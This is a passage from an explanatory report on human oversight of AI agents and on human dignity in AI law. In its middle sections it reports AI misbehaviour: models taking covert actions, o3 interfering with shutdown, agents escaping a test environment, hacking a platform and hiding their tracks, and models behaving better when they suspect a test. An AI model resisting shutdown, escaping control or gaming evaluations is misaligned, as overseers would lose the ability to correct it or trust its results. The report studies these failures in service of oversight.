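Such a test has to be fairly large. If an officer catches 8 of 20 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The test should also resemble her normal work, with a realistic number of errors and the usual time pressure, since people are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested.

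The harder problem is deciding what the right answers are. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether an overseer was biased without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. A bank can find out whether past borrowers repaid, but it has no such record for people it refused. In hiring, the software company and the employer may not agree on what counts as fair. Tests are therefore much better at measuring how well overseers catch factual mistakes than how well they catch unfair decisions.

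If the loan officer failed the test, the bank could give her fewer cases, ask for her own view before showing her the software's recommendation, or send her only the cases where the software is unsure. Medical research gives some support for getting her view first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which combining the answers of people and AI systems gave better results than either alone, because they made different kinds of mistakes. That benefit would probably shrink if the officer saw the software's answer first.

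The bank should then test the new arrangement too. If nothing it tries reduces the number of errors, it has good reason not to present her review as a safeguard, though the AI Act would still require it to assign someone to oversee the software.

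## How do AI developers apply the principles to their own models and agents?

An AI agent's work is harder for a loan officer to review than a list of refused applications. Suppose a bank uses an agent to prepare loan applications. The agent asks customers for payslips, reads their bank statements, updates records and books property valuations, taking 2,000 actions a day in total. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each action would need almost 17 hours to review one day's work.

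The bank could hire more officers, but then it would have little reason to use the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If the researcher had to approve every reply, the agent would save very little time.

Reviewing only overall results takes less work but may reveal problems too late. For example, the bank's agent might ask everyone with a foreign payslip for one extra document. Each request looks reasonable, and someone notices only after three months that these customers wait a week longer than others. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight work best when there are clear points at which a person can step in, and a stream of small actions has few of them.

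### Alternatives to checking every action

The bank could require approval only for steps that are risky or hard to reverse. The agent could read a statement freely but would need an officer's approval to send a refusal or move money. If 40 of the 2,000 actions needed approval, an officer could spend five minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. But sorting the actions beforehand is difficult. Deleting an old email is usually trivial, but not if it was the only copy of a customer's complaint.

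Another option is for the person in charge to set limits before the agent starts. Baum and colleagues call these limits a "normative agenda", which consists of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions (the circumstances in which the agent must hand over to the person). Once the agent has finished, the person reads the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda for next time.

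This approach draws on older research into automation, which divides a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to put more of their effort into the work before and after the agent acts.

The agenda includes values because an agent can do every step correctly and still fail to do what the person wanted. A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly but rush a passenger who cared more about arriving safely. A manager can usually rely on an employee's training and experience to prevent this kind of mistake, and can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. Neither works reliably with an AI agent, so the manager has to write down what a colleague would already know. This is hard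 because much of that knowledge has never been written down. For example, few banks have a written rule about being patient with a recently widowed customer, though many loan officers are.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the bank's case, someone might leave out a rule, turn a rule into poor instructions, deploy an agent that breaks one, or overlook the breach in the logs. Whoever set the agenda must answer for the outcome even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable if the bank is the one held responsible, but it would be harsh on a junior employee who had an afternoon to write the rules and could become another "moral crumple zone".

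The proposal is a philosophical argument that still needs testing. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat guardrails developers build in before deployment as a subject for further research.

Sampling takes less time. An officer who checked a random 100 of the day's 2,000 actions would need 50 minutes. If 20 of the actions were wrong, the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a few weeks of samples would give a fair estimate of the error rate. But a single disastrous action would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample, and even then the officer would see it after the damage was done.

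The bank can also review records afterwards, but ordinary logs may not contain what the reviewer needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of two agents in one organisation, one allowed to read confidential information about a deal and the other allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that both agents stayed within their permissions, but not whether the confidential information reached the traders, which is what an investigator wants to know.

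The same problem affects evidence of oversight. A log might record that the agent sent a refusal at 10:42, but not whether an officer had the authority and enough time to stop it. Janssen argues that a record can only prove this if it labels events in legally relevant terms and shows how they are connected. Even then, the record could be incomplete or false. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings with richer records, but had reported no results by July 2026.

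### How often do people step in?

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published some of the few figures on how people supervise agents. In February 2026 it reported on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

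This looks like a shift from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (human on the loop). It might also reflect differences between users, since those who distrust the agent may stop using it before they become experienced.

Anthropic reported the following month that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like a recruiter's override rate, this figure is ambiguous, because the agent may have asked mostly for sensible things or users may have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic was worried about the second possibility, so it added a mode in which another AI model screens the agent's actions. In a small test, that model missed 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

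Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is useful, but it depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify the actions of agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the bank's agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, which one officer could easily check. But programmers account for much of the use of agents, and they can usually restore an earlier version of their work. The rate may be higher for an agent that writes to customers, because it can't unsend a letter.

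### What do developers tell their models to do?

An agent is easier to supervise if it doesn't resist. Developers therefore write rules for how their models should behave, and these often cover well-being and dignity too. The current version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains at length the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises often, is closer to a rulebook with examples.

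Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

The table compares the three, using the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

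| Matter | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and shutdown | Claude should not undermine the ability of those in charge to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems | Models must not pursue "self-preservation" or "evading shutdown" as goals | Models must never resist correction or shutdown by authorised people |
| Users' well-being | Claude should be engaging only in the way "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is | Models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance | AI should help people live "healthier, happier, and more productive lives" |
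| Dignity | Claude should not "demean or disrespect users in ways they would not want" | "Human safety and human rights are paramount" | "People matter more than AI" |
| Used in training? | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

All three companies want models to accept shutdown, but their approaches differ. Anthropic lets Claude disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as long as it does not lie, sabotage work or try to escape control. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself, and people would then need to be able to correct it even when it is confident that it is right.

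OpenAI's rule for agents is more procedural. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The agreement must also set a time when the model and any agents working for it will stop unless someone authorises them to continue. This is close to the agenda that Baum and colleagues propose. At the bank, an unwatched agent would eventually stop by itself.

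Microsoft's draft is the strictest about how a model finishes a task. Any violation of the code counts as a failure, so an agent that broke a rule to complete a perfect loan file would have failed. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models may not widen the goals they receive. If they delegate work to other agents, those agents must follow limits at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down. The effect of this requirement depends largely on who is authorised to give such instructions. The bank's head of credit presumably is, but a customer who wants the agent to stop emailing them may not be.

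Microsoft states the broadest aim on well-being. Tilo (2026) reports in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* that the company's "single overriding objective" is for people to keep "meaningful control" of AI so that it can improve their lives. But health, happiness and productivity can conflict, for instance when someone asks for help with a report at three in the morning. Microsoft has asked the public how its AI should treat a user in a sensitive state, so it has not settled some of the hardest cases.

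Suleyman has gone further in public, calling for AI that "always prioritizes human well-being", according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. Taken literally, this would require an agent working for the bank to put the customer's well-being ahead of the bank's profits, and few banks would buy such an agent.

Anthropic and OpenAI give more specific guidance, but it mainly covers how a model should treat the person using it. When a bank uses an agent to process applications, the agent's user is a bank employee and the applicant is a third party. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards third parties, though not to represent their interests. A rejected applicant could therefore expect a truthful and polite letter, but could not expect Claude to argue their case.

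The dignity provisions also give the customer limited help. Microsoft's statement that "People matter more than AI" ranks people above machines but doesn't address the equal worth of people, which is what intrinsic dignity is about. A bank could sincerely agree with it and still treat its poorer customers with contempt. Anthropic's rule against demeaning users is narrower but easier to test, because a reader can read a conversation and judge whether the model insulted someone.

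Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about whether their models might matter morally. Microsoft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status, according to BNN Bloomberg. Both companies still want people to be able to shut their models down.

### Which rules do developers train and test?

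Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and to judge Claude's answers during training. OpenAI trains some of its models to reason about written rules before they respond. When Microsoft published its draft code of conduct, it had not yet used the draft in training. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), the company planned to revise the draft after a six-week consultation due to end in late October, and to use the new version to guide development from 2027. There are therefore no results yet on whether the code changes how Microsoft's models behave.

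In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained two models on written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from the user. Across a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that training on written rules can have a large effect.

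Results on shutdown are less reassuring. In 2025 another research group, Palisade Research, told several models working on maths problems to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, while the Claude and Gemini models in the test complied every time. A 7% rate is harder to tolerate here than it might be for a minor fault, because people use a stop button mainly when something else has already gone wrong.

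These tests cover honesty and shutdown, which are relatively easy to score; for instance, a tester can check whether a model stopped. It is much harder to check whether the model improved a user's life, which is partly why developers' claims about well-being have weaker support.

### Can developers judge their own models?

One objection is that the same company writes the rules, trains the model on them and judges whether it complies. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI can each change their rules whenever they like. Commercial interests could also influence the judgment, because a company that finds a serious violation may have to delay a product.

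When writing the draft, Microsoft consulted experts in law, ethics, philosophy and other fields and held focus groups with members of the public. It then asked everyone for comments. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* also describes an alliance with 18 universities for red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Publishing the rules helps too, because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised.

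Consultation may improve the rules, but the company still applies them to its own models. Outside testing addresses this problem better, provided that the testers can choose what to examine and can publish results the company dislikes.

Recent incidents show that a written rule is poor evidence that a model will follow it. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They at times tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI already had a published rulebook at the time. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent had sent malicious files to real people during a safety evaluation. Both incidents arose in testing, where conditions can differ from those in a released product.

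Suleyman called the Hugging Face incident "a warning shot" and urged AI companies to coordinate. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI itself confirmed what had happened.

Developers reply that they don't rely on the model's good behaviour alone. Tilo reports that Microsoft's code works alongside classifiers (programs that detect forbidden content), monitoring, deployment controls and incident response procedures. This is a strong reply, because a control outside the model, such as blocking an agent from moving money, can work even when the model ignores its rules. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an earlier essay from Microsoft AI, also argued for AI "within limits" and against systems with high degrees of autonomy.

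A further objection is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well only in tests could still get good results. In OpenAI and Apollo Research's own study, the trained models more often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they took fewer covert actions when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models noticing the test.

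Anthropic looked for the same effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. In one automated audit, about 13% of the conversations included a comment from the model that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Developers reply that they can detect the problem this way, make tests more realistic and study models in ordinary use. These methods help, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a good test score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

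### Is there enough time to check?

All of these checks take time, and the debate about oversight now includes how quickly companies release AI. The European Commission's science and ethics advisers have issued a joint statement on meaningful oversight and the pace of deployment.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and called for companies to pace AI development. He meant that they should take the time to align and safeguard their models, not that they should stop training them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted society to "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" in a world where AI could do most tasks, a concern similar to UNESCO's about how humanity sees itself.

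The pace of model releases also matters to the bank. Suppose it needs three months to find out whether its officers can catch an agent's mistakes, but the developer replaces the underlying model every two months. The bank would never have test results for the agent it was using. It could keep the old model for longer, if the developer still offered it, or give the new one fewer powers until the tests were finished. Developers could also help by voluntarily slowing down, but they would have to resist the commercial pressure that Amodei described.

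## What does respect for human dignity rule out?

Even if a bank's tests show that its loan officers catch most of the software's errors, the bank could still face the complaint that it treats customers as numbers. That complaint is about dignity, so reducing errors further would not answer it. Judging whether the complaint is fair requires knowing what kinds of treatment dignity forbids.

### Worth and rank

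Dignity was once mainly a matter of rank. Ulgen notes in *AI and the Crisis of the Self* that the ancient Romans used *dignitas* to set people of high standing apart from the common people. Status dignity still depends on standing, so a person can lose it.

Nobody can lose intrinsic dignity. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), however, others can violate the respect that a person is owed because of their dignity. For example, a bank that ignores a bankrupt customer's objections may wrong that customer without diminishing their dignity.

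Dignity can protect people's choices or restrict them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls empowerment and constraint. One of its examples of constraint is the ban on "dwarf tossing", an entertainment in which people throw a person of short stature. France's highest administrative court upheld such a ban in 1995, although the performer wanted to keep the job. If dignity is empowerment, a customer may choose to let a machine decide on a loan, but if it is constraint, a court could hold that nobody should accept such treatment, even willingly.

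Another approach starts from what people experience as violations. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, borrow three categories from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal:

- **Humiliation:** making someone helpless or insignificant, or taking away their control over how others see them.
- **Instrumentalisation:** treating someone as exchangeable and only a means to an end.
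- **Rejection of a person's gift:** making someone superfluous, or refusing to recognise what they contribute.

A customer who gets a biased score and can't find out how it works might suffer the first of these. The third is so broad that it could cover almost any job a machine takes over, including those of bank clerks replaced by cash machines. The loss is real, but few people would want a law against everything that causes it.

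### Kant's rule and the object test

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of what intrinsic dignity forbids. He argued that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "never simply as a means" but always also as an end.

People use each other as means all the time, and on a common reading of Kant this becomes wrong when the person being used has no chance to agree to it. A customer uses a loan officer to get a mortgage, and the officer uses customers to earn a salary. Neither does anything wrong, because each understands the arrangement and can decline it. A lender who hides a fee does wrong, because customers can't consent to a fee they don't know about.

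Credit scoring is a harder case. Customers know the bank will assess them but usually don't know how. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, point out that when the criteria are secret, people may not know what they are agreeing to.

Kant based dignity on the capacity to reason, and Ulgen discusses the objection that this seems to leave out young children and some people with mental disabilities. German law avoids the problem by giving dignity to every person, whatever their mental or physical state.

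Germany's 1949 constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the legal scholar Günter Dürig turned Kant's idea into a test for judges. Under this test, known as the object formula, the state violates dignity if it reduces a person to a mere object. The Federal Constitutional Court asks whether the state's treatment of a person generally calls into question their status as a conscious subject or as a holder of rights.

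The test is less strict than it sounds. In a 1970 case about phone tapping, the same court accepted that people are often objects of the law, since they must obey it whether they like it or not. A tax office that calculates a bill from a formula doesn't violate anyone's dignity. The court therefore decides case by case, which works for judges but gives software developers little guidance.

### The hijacked aircraft

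The court's 2006 judgment shows what the test can rule out. Germany passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a stolen light aircraft in 2003. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people challenged this power, arguing that it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

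The court agreed. Passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless in the hijackers' hands. If the state shoots the plane down, it also treats them as objects, because it kills them as a means of saving others.

The judges considered several arguments for the law:

| Argument for shooting | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Passengers accept the risk when they board | This is an "entirely preposterous fiction" |
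| They are going to die anyway | Dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live, and nobody on the ground can be sure that they will die |
| They have become part of the weapon | This treats them as things, which is exactly what dignity forbids |
| The state must protect people on the ground | It must, but only by means that the constitution allows |

The court held, however, that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them responsible for their own choices, and they could turn back at any time. Shooting down an unmanned aircraft raised no dignity problem either. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

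The court treated dignity here as an absolute limit, so the numbers did not matter, even if there were ten passengers on the plane and 50,000 people in the stadium below. Many people find this hard to accept, because the people in the stadium have dignity too and the state would be letting them die. The court's position depends on a moral difference between killing someone and failing to save someone else.

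The Act also required a minister to give the order, so a human was in the loop. This did not satisfy the court, which objected to what the state would do to the passengers, no matter who decided it. Human oversight therefore cannot make every use of AI compatible with dignity.

It would be difficult to show that a bank had reduced a customer to an object by refusing them a loan, because the customer can complain, go to another lender and take the bank to court.

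### The EU Charter and the AI treaty

Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that human dignity is inviolable and "must be respected and protected". The Charter's official explanations, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven quote, describe dignity both as a right in itself and as "the real basis of fundamental rights". But the Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. A customer refused by a private bank would normally need a more specific law to challenge the decision.

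Article 7 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout an AI system's life cycle. The study behind the treaty concluded in 2020 that existing law did not protect human rights well enough from AI, as Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*.

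The treaty's explanatory report makes this somewhat more specific. It warns against uses of AI that dehumanise people, undermine their agency or reduce them to "mere data points". The last of these is close to the German object test. The report also warns against making AI seem human in ways that interfere with dignity, which the older documents did not mention. For example, a debt collection agency might have a chatbot pose as a sympathetic employee to get a customer to reveal their savings.

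The explanatory report is not binding, and Article 7 lets each country choose its own measures. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign the convention in September 2024, but it takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

Countries may also understand Article 7 differently. Canopy Forum's *What Kind of Concept Is Human Dignity?* reviews a book by the legal scholar Andrea Pin on courts in Canada, Colombia, Egypt, Israel and the EU. Pin found that judges draw on local religious and cultural traditions when they interpret dignity, and apply it to questions as different as social justice and bioethics. The reviewer, Joseph David, sees this openness as a strength because it lets judges adapt the idea to new situations. It is less helpful to a company that wants to sell one product in all these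 places and needs to know in advance what is allowed.

### Three bans in the AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Three of the bans are closely connected with dignity. The table gives the justifications for them from the Act's preamble and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

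| Ban | What it covers | Role of dignity | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort someone's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | People should not become tools for someone else's ends | Autonomy, free choice and well-being |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Taking advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar effects | The same, with special concern for people who are easiest to exploit | Autonomy, well-being and the rights of children |
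| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their social behaviour or personality, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | The preamble states that such scoring may violate a right to dignity | Non-discrimination, equality, justice and privacy |

For the first two bans, the Commission counts autonomy as an essential part of dignity, so it is hard to tell how much each one supports the bans. For social scoring, the preamble names both dignity and non-discrimination.

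Dignity helps explain these bans, but a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone violated a person's dignity. The legal tests concern distorted decisions, significant harm and unfair treatment, which makes the bans easier to enforce but narrower than Kant's rule. Suppose a lender's chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a customer into a loan that suits them well. Kant would object to the lie, but the ban on manipulation would probably not apply, because the loan is unlikely to cause significant harm.

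Orwat and colleagues reported a similar criticism of the Commission's original proposal in 2021, that the conditions attached to the bans could make them almost meaningless. Legislators later extended the ban on social scoring, which at first covered only public authorities, to companies.

An ordinary credit score is still legal, because a bank that predicts repayment from income and past debts is using information relevant to lending. If the bank also lowered a customer's score for quarrelling with neighbours or posting angry comments online, it would come much closer to breaking the ban.

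### Can a machine respect the person it kills?

The argument about dignity is most serious for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. A soldier can recognise that a target is a person and hold fire, whereas a machine compares sensor data with a target profile and can't understand that it is killing someone. On this view, the machine treats even a lawful target as an object.

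Critics such as the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher reply that the victim is no worse off than under human fire. Human control doesn't guarantee respect. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't consider each person it kills either, and soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred. Ulgen cites evidence that remote drone pilots can become morally disengaged and have trouble identifying targets in complex situations. If an autonomous weapon mistakenly killed fewer people, that would be a strong reason to use it, since civilians' lives and dignity matter too.

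This reply works well against the claim that death by machine is worse for the person who dies, but less well if dignity is about how the state treats people. In the aircraft case, the court asked on what grounds the state was killing the passengers, and it made no difference that they might have died anyway.

The same case suggests a way to distinguish some weapons, although the judgment was about the use of force outside war and does not directly apply to a battlefield. The court accepted force against attackers because it responded to their own conduct and they could still turn back. A weapon that shoots down incoming missiles targets no one. A weapon that fires at any adult carrying a long object near a road doesn't respond to that person's conduct, and it may be unable to recognise a surrender. Landmines and much artillery fire fail this test too. This is a difficulty for opponents of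 autonomous weapons, because the argument from dignity, if it succeeds, also rules out some older weapons.

Governments have not agreed on any of this. They discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners thought the text was weaker than it should have been, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

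Those negotiations did not begin at the convention's review conference in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed them, and halfway through the week 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

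On the final night of UN talks on AI weapons, states argued largely about wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a draft at two in the morning called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been dropped. Løvold's account appears in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same outcome. States will spend up to two more years elaborating a possible agreement, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

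The drafts that Løvold describes were about whether a new agreement would be binding and whether it would add to the existing laws of war. None of the wording Løvold quotes from them mentions dignity. The idea of dignity has helped build public support for a ban, but diplomats have not turned it into a rule that a weapons designer could follow.

### Is there a right to a decision by a person?

A less extreme dispute is whether people have a right to be judged by another person. According to Orwat and colleagues, Article 22 of the GDPR was originally meant to stop organisations from treating people as mere objects, but its exceptions allow many automated decisions. If people have a moral right to be judged by a person, the bank might wrong the customer by leaving the refusal to software, even if the refusal is correct and legal.

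One argument for the right is that software assesses people by what others have done. It groups a customer with people who had similar incomes and debts, and predicts that the customer will behave as they did. A fully automated system usually doesn't gather other information about the person, such as whether an illness caused last year's missed payments.

A Finnish tribunal took this argument seriously in 2018, in the case of a man whom a lender's automated system had refused credit. The system took account of his sex, first language, age and place of residence. Orwat and colleagues note that the tribunal objected both to the use of protected characteristics and to judging his creditworthiness from statistics about other people. Taken literally, the second objection would rule out nearly all credit scoring. Lenders would then have to rely more on personal impressions, which also have a poor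 record on discrimination.

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue instead from equality between citizens. They hold that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, as a juror could one day be a defendant. A machine can't be judged in this way. This is a persuasive reason to have people decide criminal cases, but it is weaker for bank loans, because customers don't expect their loan officer to be open to the same judgment.

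Sometimes a person's involvement is part of what makes an activity valuable. Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the example of a university that wants software to plan students' courses. The software might choose suitable courses, but a human adviser also builds trust, notices anxiety and encourages students to try something unfamiliar. Human involvement may add some of this value to a first mortgage application, but almost certainly not to a request to raise a credit card limit by €200.

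The main argument against a right to a human decision is that human decisions are often no better than those made by machines. People also think in categories, and their real reasons can be as hard to inspect as any algorithm. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2020 that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Requiring a human decision-maker also makes decisions slower and more expensive, and the customer gains little dignity if that person just approves the software's output.

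Technology has weakened one argument for the right. Orwat and colleagues wrote in 2022 that algorithms cannot give reasons for their decisions. A language model can now read a customer's letter about an illness, take it into account and write a reasoned reply. The reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision, but the same is true of many human explanations. Supporters now have to rely more on the idea that someone should be answerable for the reasons.

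### Do people feel less respected?

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee asked people to read about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants considered the two equally fair at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but considered the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, which they thought required human skills.

In a 2022 experiment, Paul Formosa and colleagues asked participants about respect in imagined medical decisions. Participants generally preferred a human decision-maker and saw AI as dehumanising. How respectfully they felt treated depended more on who made the decision for diagnoses, and more on whether they got what they needed for the allocation of limited medical resources.

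A loan is more like the second kind of decision, so the refused customer may care most about the refusal itself. Research on companies is consistent with this. In ten studies published in 2022, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that people reacted less positively to being accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections. These studies measured reactions to the decision and the company, which are not quite the same as feeling respected.

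Most participants in this research only imagined a decision, and many people have become more used to AI since then. Feelings are also an imperfect guide to dignity, since people can feel respected by a fraudster or insulted by a fair judge. The experiments are more useful for deciding where to offer human involvement than for proving that anyone has a right to it.

These findings suggest that offering a human decision-maker matters most when a decision depends on judging someone's character or abilities, and the arguments about dignity suggest that it also matters when the consequences are very serious. A right to ask for a human fits these findings better than a general ban on automated decisions, because customers who prefer an automated decision can still have one.

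### What a risk assessment would need

A company that wants to assess risks to dignity before it releases a system has little to go on. Orwat and colleagues found that nobody had yet worked out the features of dignity that an assessor would need. Among other things, an assessor would have to know:

- when a system treats someone as a mere object or instrument
- what makes a person's consent to the treatment valid
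- what counts as contempt, humiliation or manipulation
- what people need in order to make their own decisions and develop freely.

Court judgments provide only part of this, because judges usually rule on one case after the event, when the facts are known, while an assessor has to set a general rule beforehand for thousands of people. For example, a bank might combine a customer's spending records with location data and shopping history. At some point the profile is complete enough to amount to surveillance of the customer's whole life, but no court has told the bank where that point is.

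Orwat and colleagues suggest defining in advance the conditions under which automated decisions should be prohibited. They say this could be especially relevant when the organisation can't explain the criteria and how it weighs them, or when the decision concerns something essential to a decent life. An unexplained refusal of a mortgage on a family's only home could fit both situations.

These conditions still leave difficult choices, such as whether buying a home is essential for a family that can rent one. Orwat and colleagues argue that such choices need scientific and political debate to be legitimate. Without that debate, the company selling the scoring software may decide what dignity requires of its own product.

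## Does dignity add anything to rights, autonomy and fairness?

Suppose the company that sells the bank's scoring software concludes that respect for dignity requires a reason for every refusal, a way to appeal and equal treatment of similar customers. A sceptic could reply that the company might have drawn up the same list without the word "dignity". The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin made this argument about medicine in a short 2003 essay, *Dignity is a useless concept*, and philosophers have since applied it to AI.

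### The case against the word

Macklin claimed that dignity "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy" (quoted in *Dignity as recognition respect*). On this view, a doctor who obtains consent, keeps records confidential and doesn't discriminate has done everything that dignity requires. Her test case was medical students who practise inserting breathing tubes into people who have just died. Some ethicists thought this violated the dignity of the dead. Macklin replied that a corpse has no autonomy to respect, and that any real objection rests on the wishes of living relatives.

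Her essay provoked many replies, some of which attacked claims she had not made, according to *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020). *Undignified bioethics* sums up the sceptics' case, which is that dignity is indeterminate and redundant and tends to be reactionary. The paper accepts that dignity has several coherent meanings but argues that each is fundamentally flawed.

*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about AI. It begins with the many meanings of "dignity". Besides intrinsic dignity, people use the word for high rank, good manners and virtuous conduct, which are all forms of status dignity. The EU AI Act uses the word six times without defining it.

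They also argue that dignity often stands in for more concrete values, such as equality, autonomy or protection from harm. A UN report they cite links dignity to manipulation, discrimination, surveillance and AI-assisted targeting, among other things. A bank reading this list would have some idea how to prevent discrimination, but it would learn nothing more about what to do from the word "dignity".

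Another complaint is that appeals to dignity end arguments too early. Critics in bioethics have called dignity a "conversation stopper". The word stirs strong feelings, so a campaigner can use it to rule out a technology without giving a reason.

Finally, people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people. If an older woman needs help with washing, an opponent might argue that a robot would handle her like an object, while a supporter might argue that it would spare her from undressing in front of a stranger. The opponent cares about human contact and the supporter about privacy, and they would probably make more progress by comparing those two concerns directly.

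This last complaint is weaker than the others because, as Rueda and colleagues concede, it applies to other principles too. People disagree, for example, about whether fairness means offering every borrower the same interest rate or charging risky borrowers more, but few would conclude that banks should stop talking about fairness.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defends dignity as a "debate stopper" that makes certain justifications inadmissible. Once people describe a group as tools or obstacles, they can much more easily justify making it suffer. This is a good reason to keep the word "dignity" for proposals that sacrifice some people to others' goals. This argument doesn't help much with care robots, since hardly anyone who supports them thinks of older people as mere tools.

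### How can anyone damage a worth that nobody can lose?

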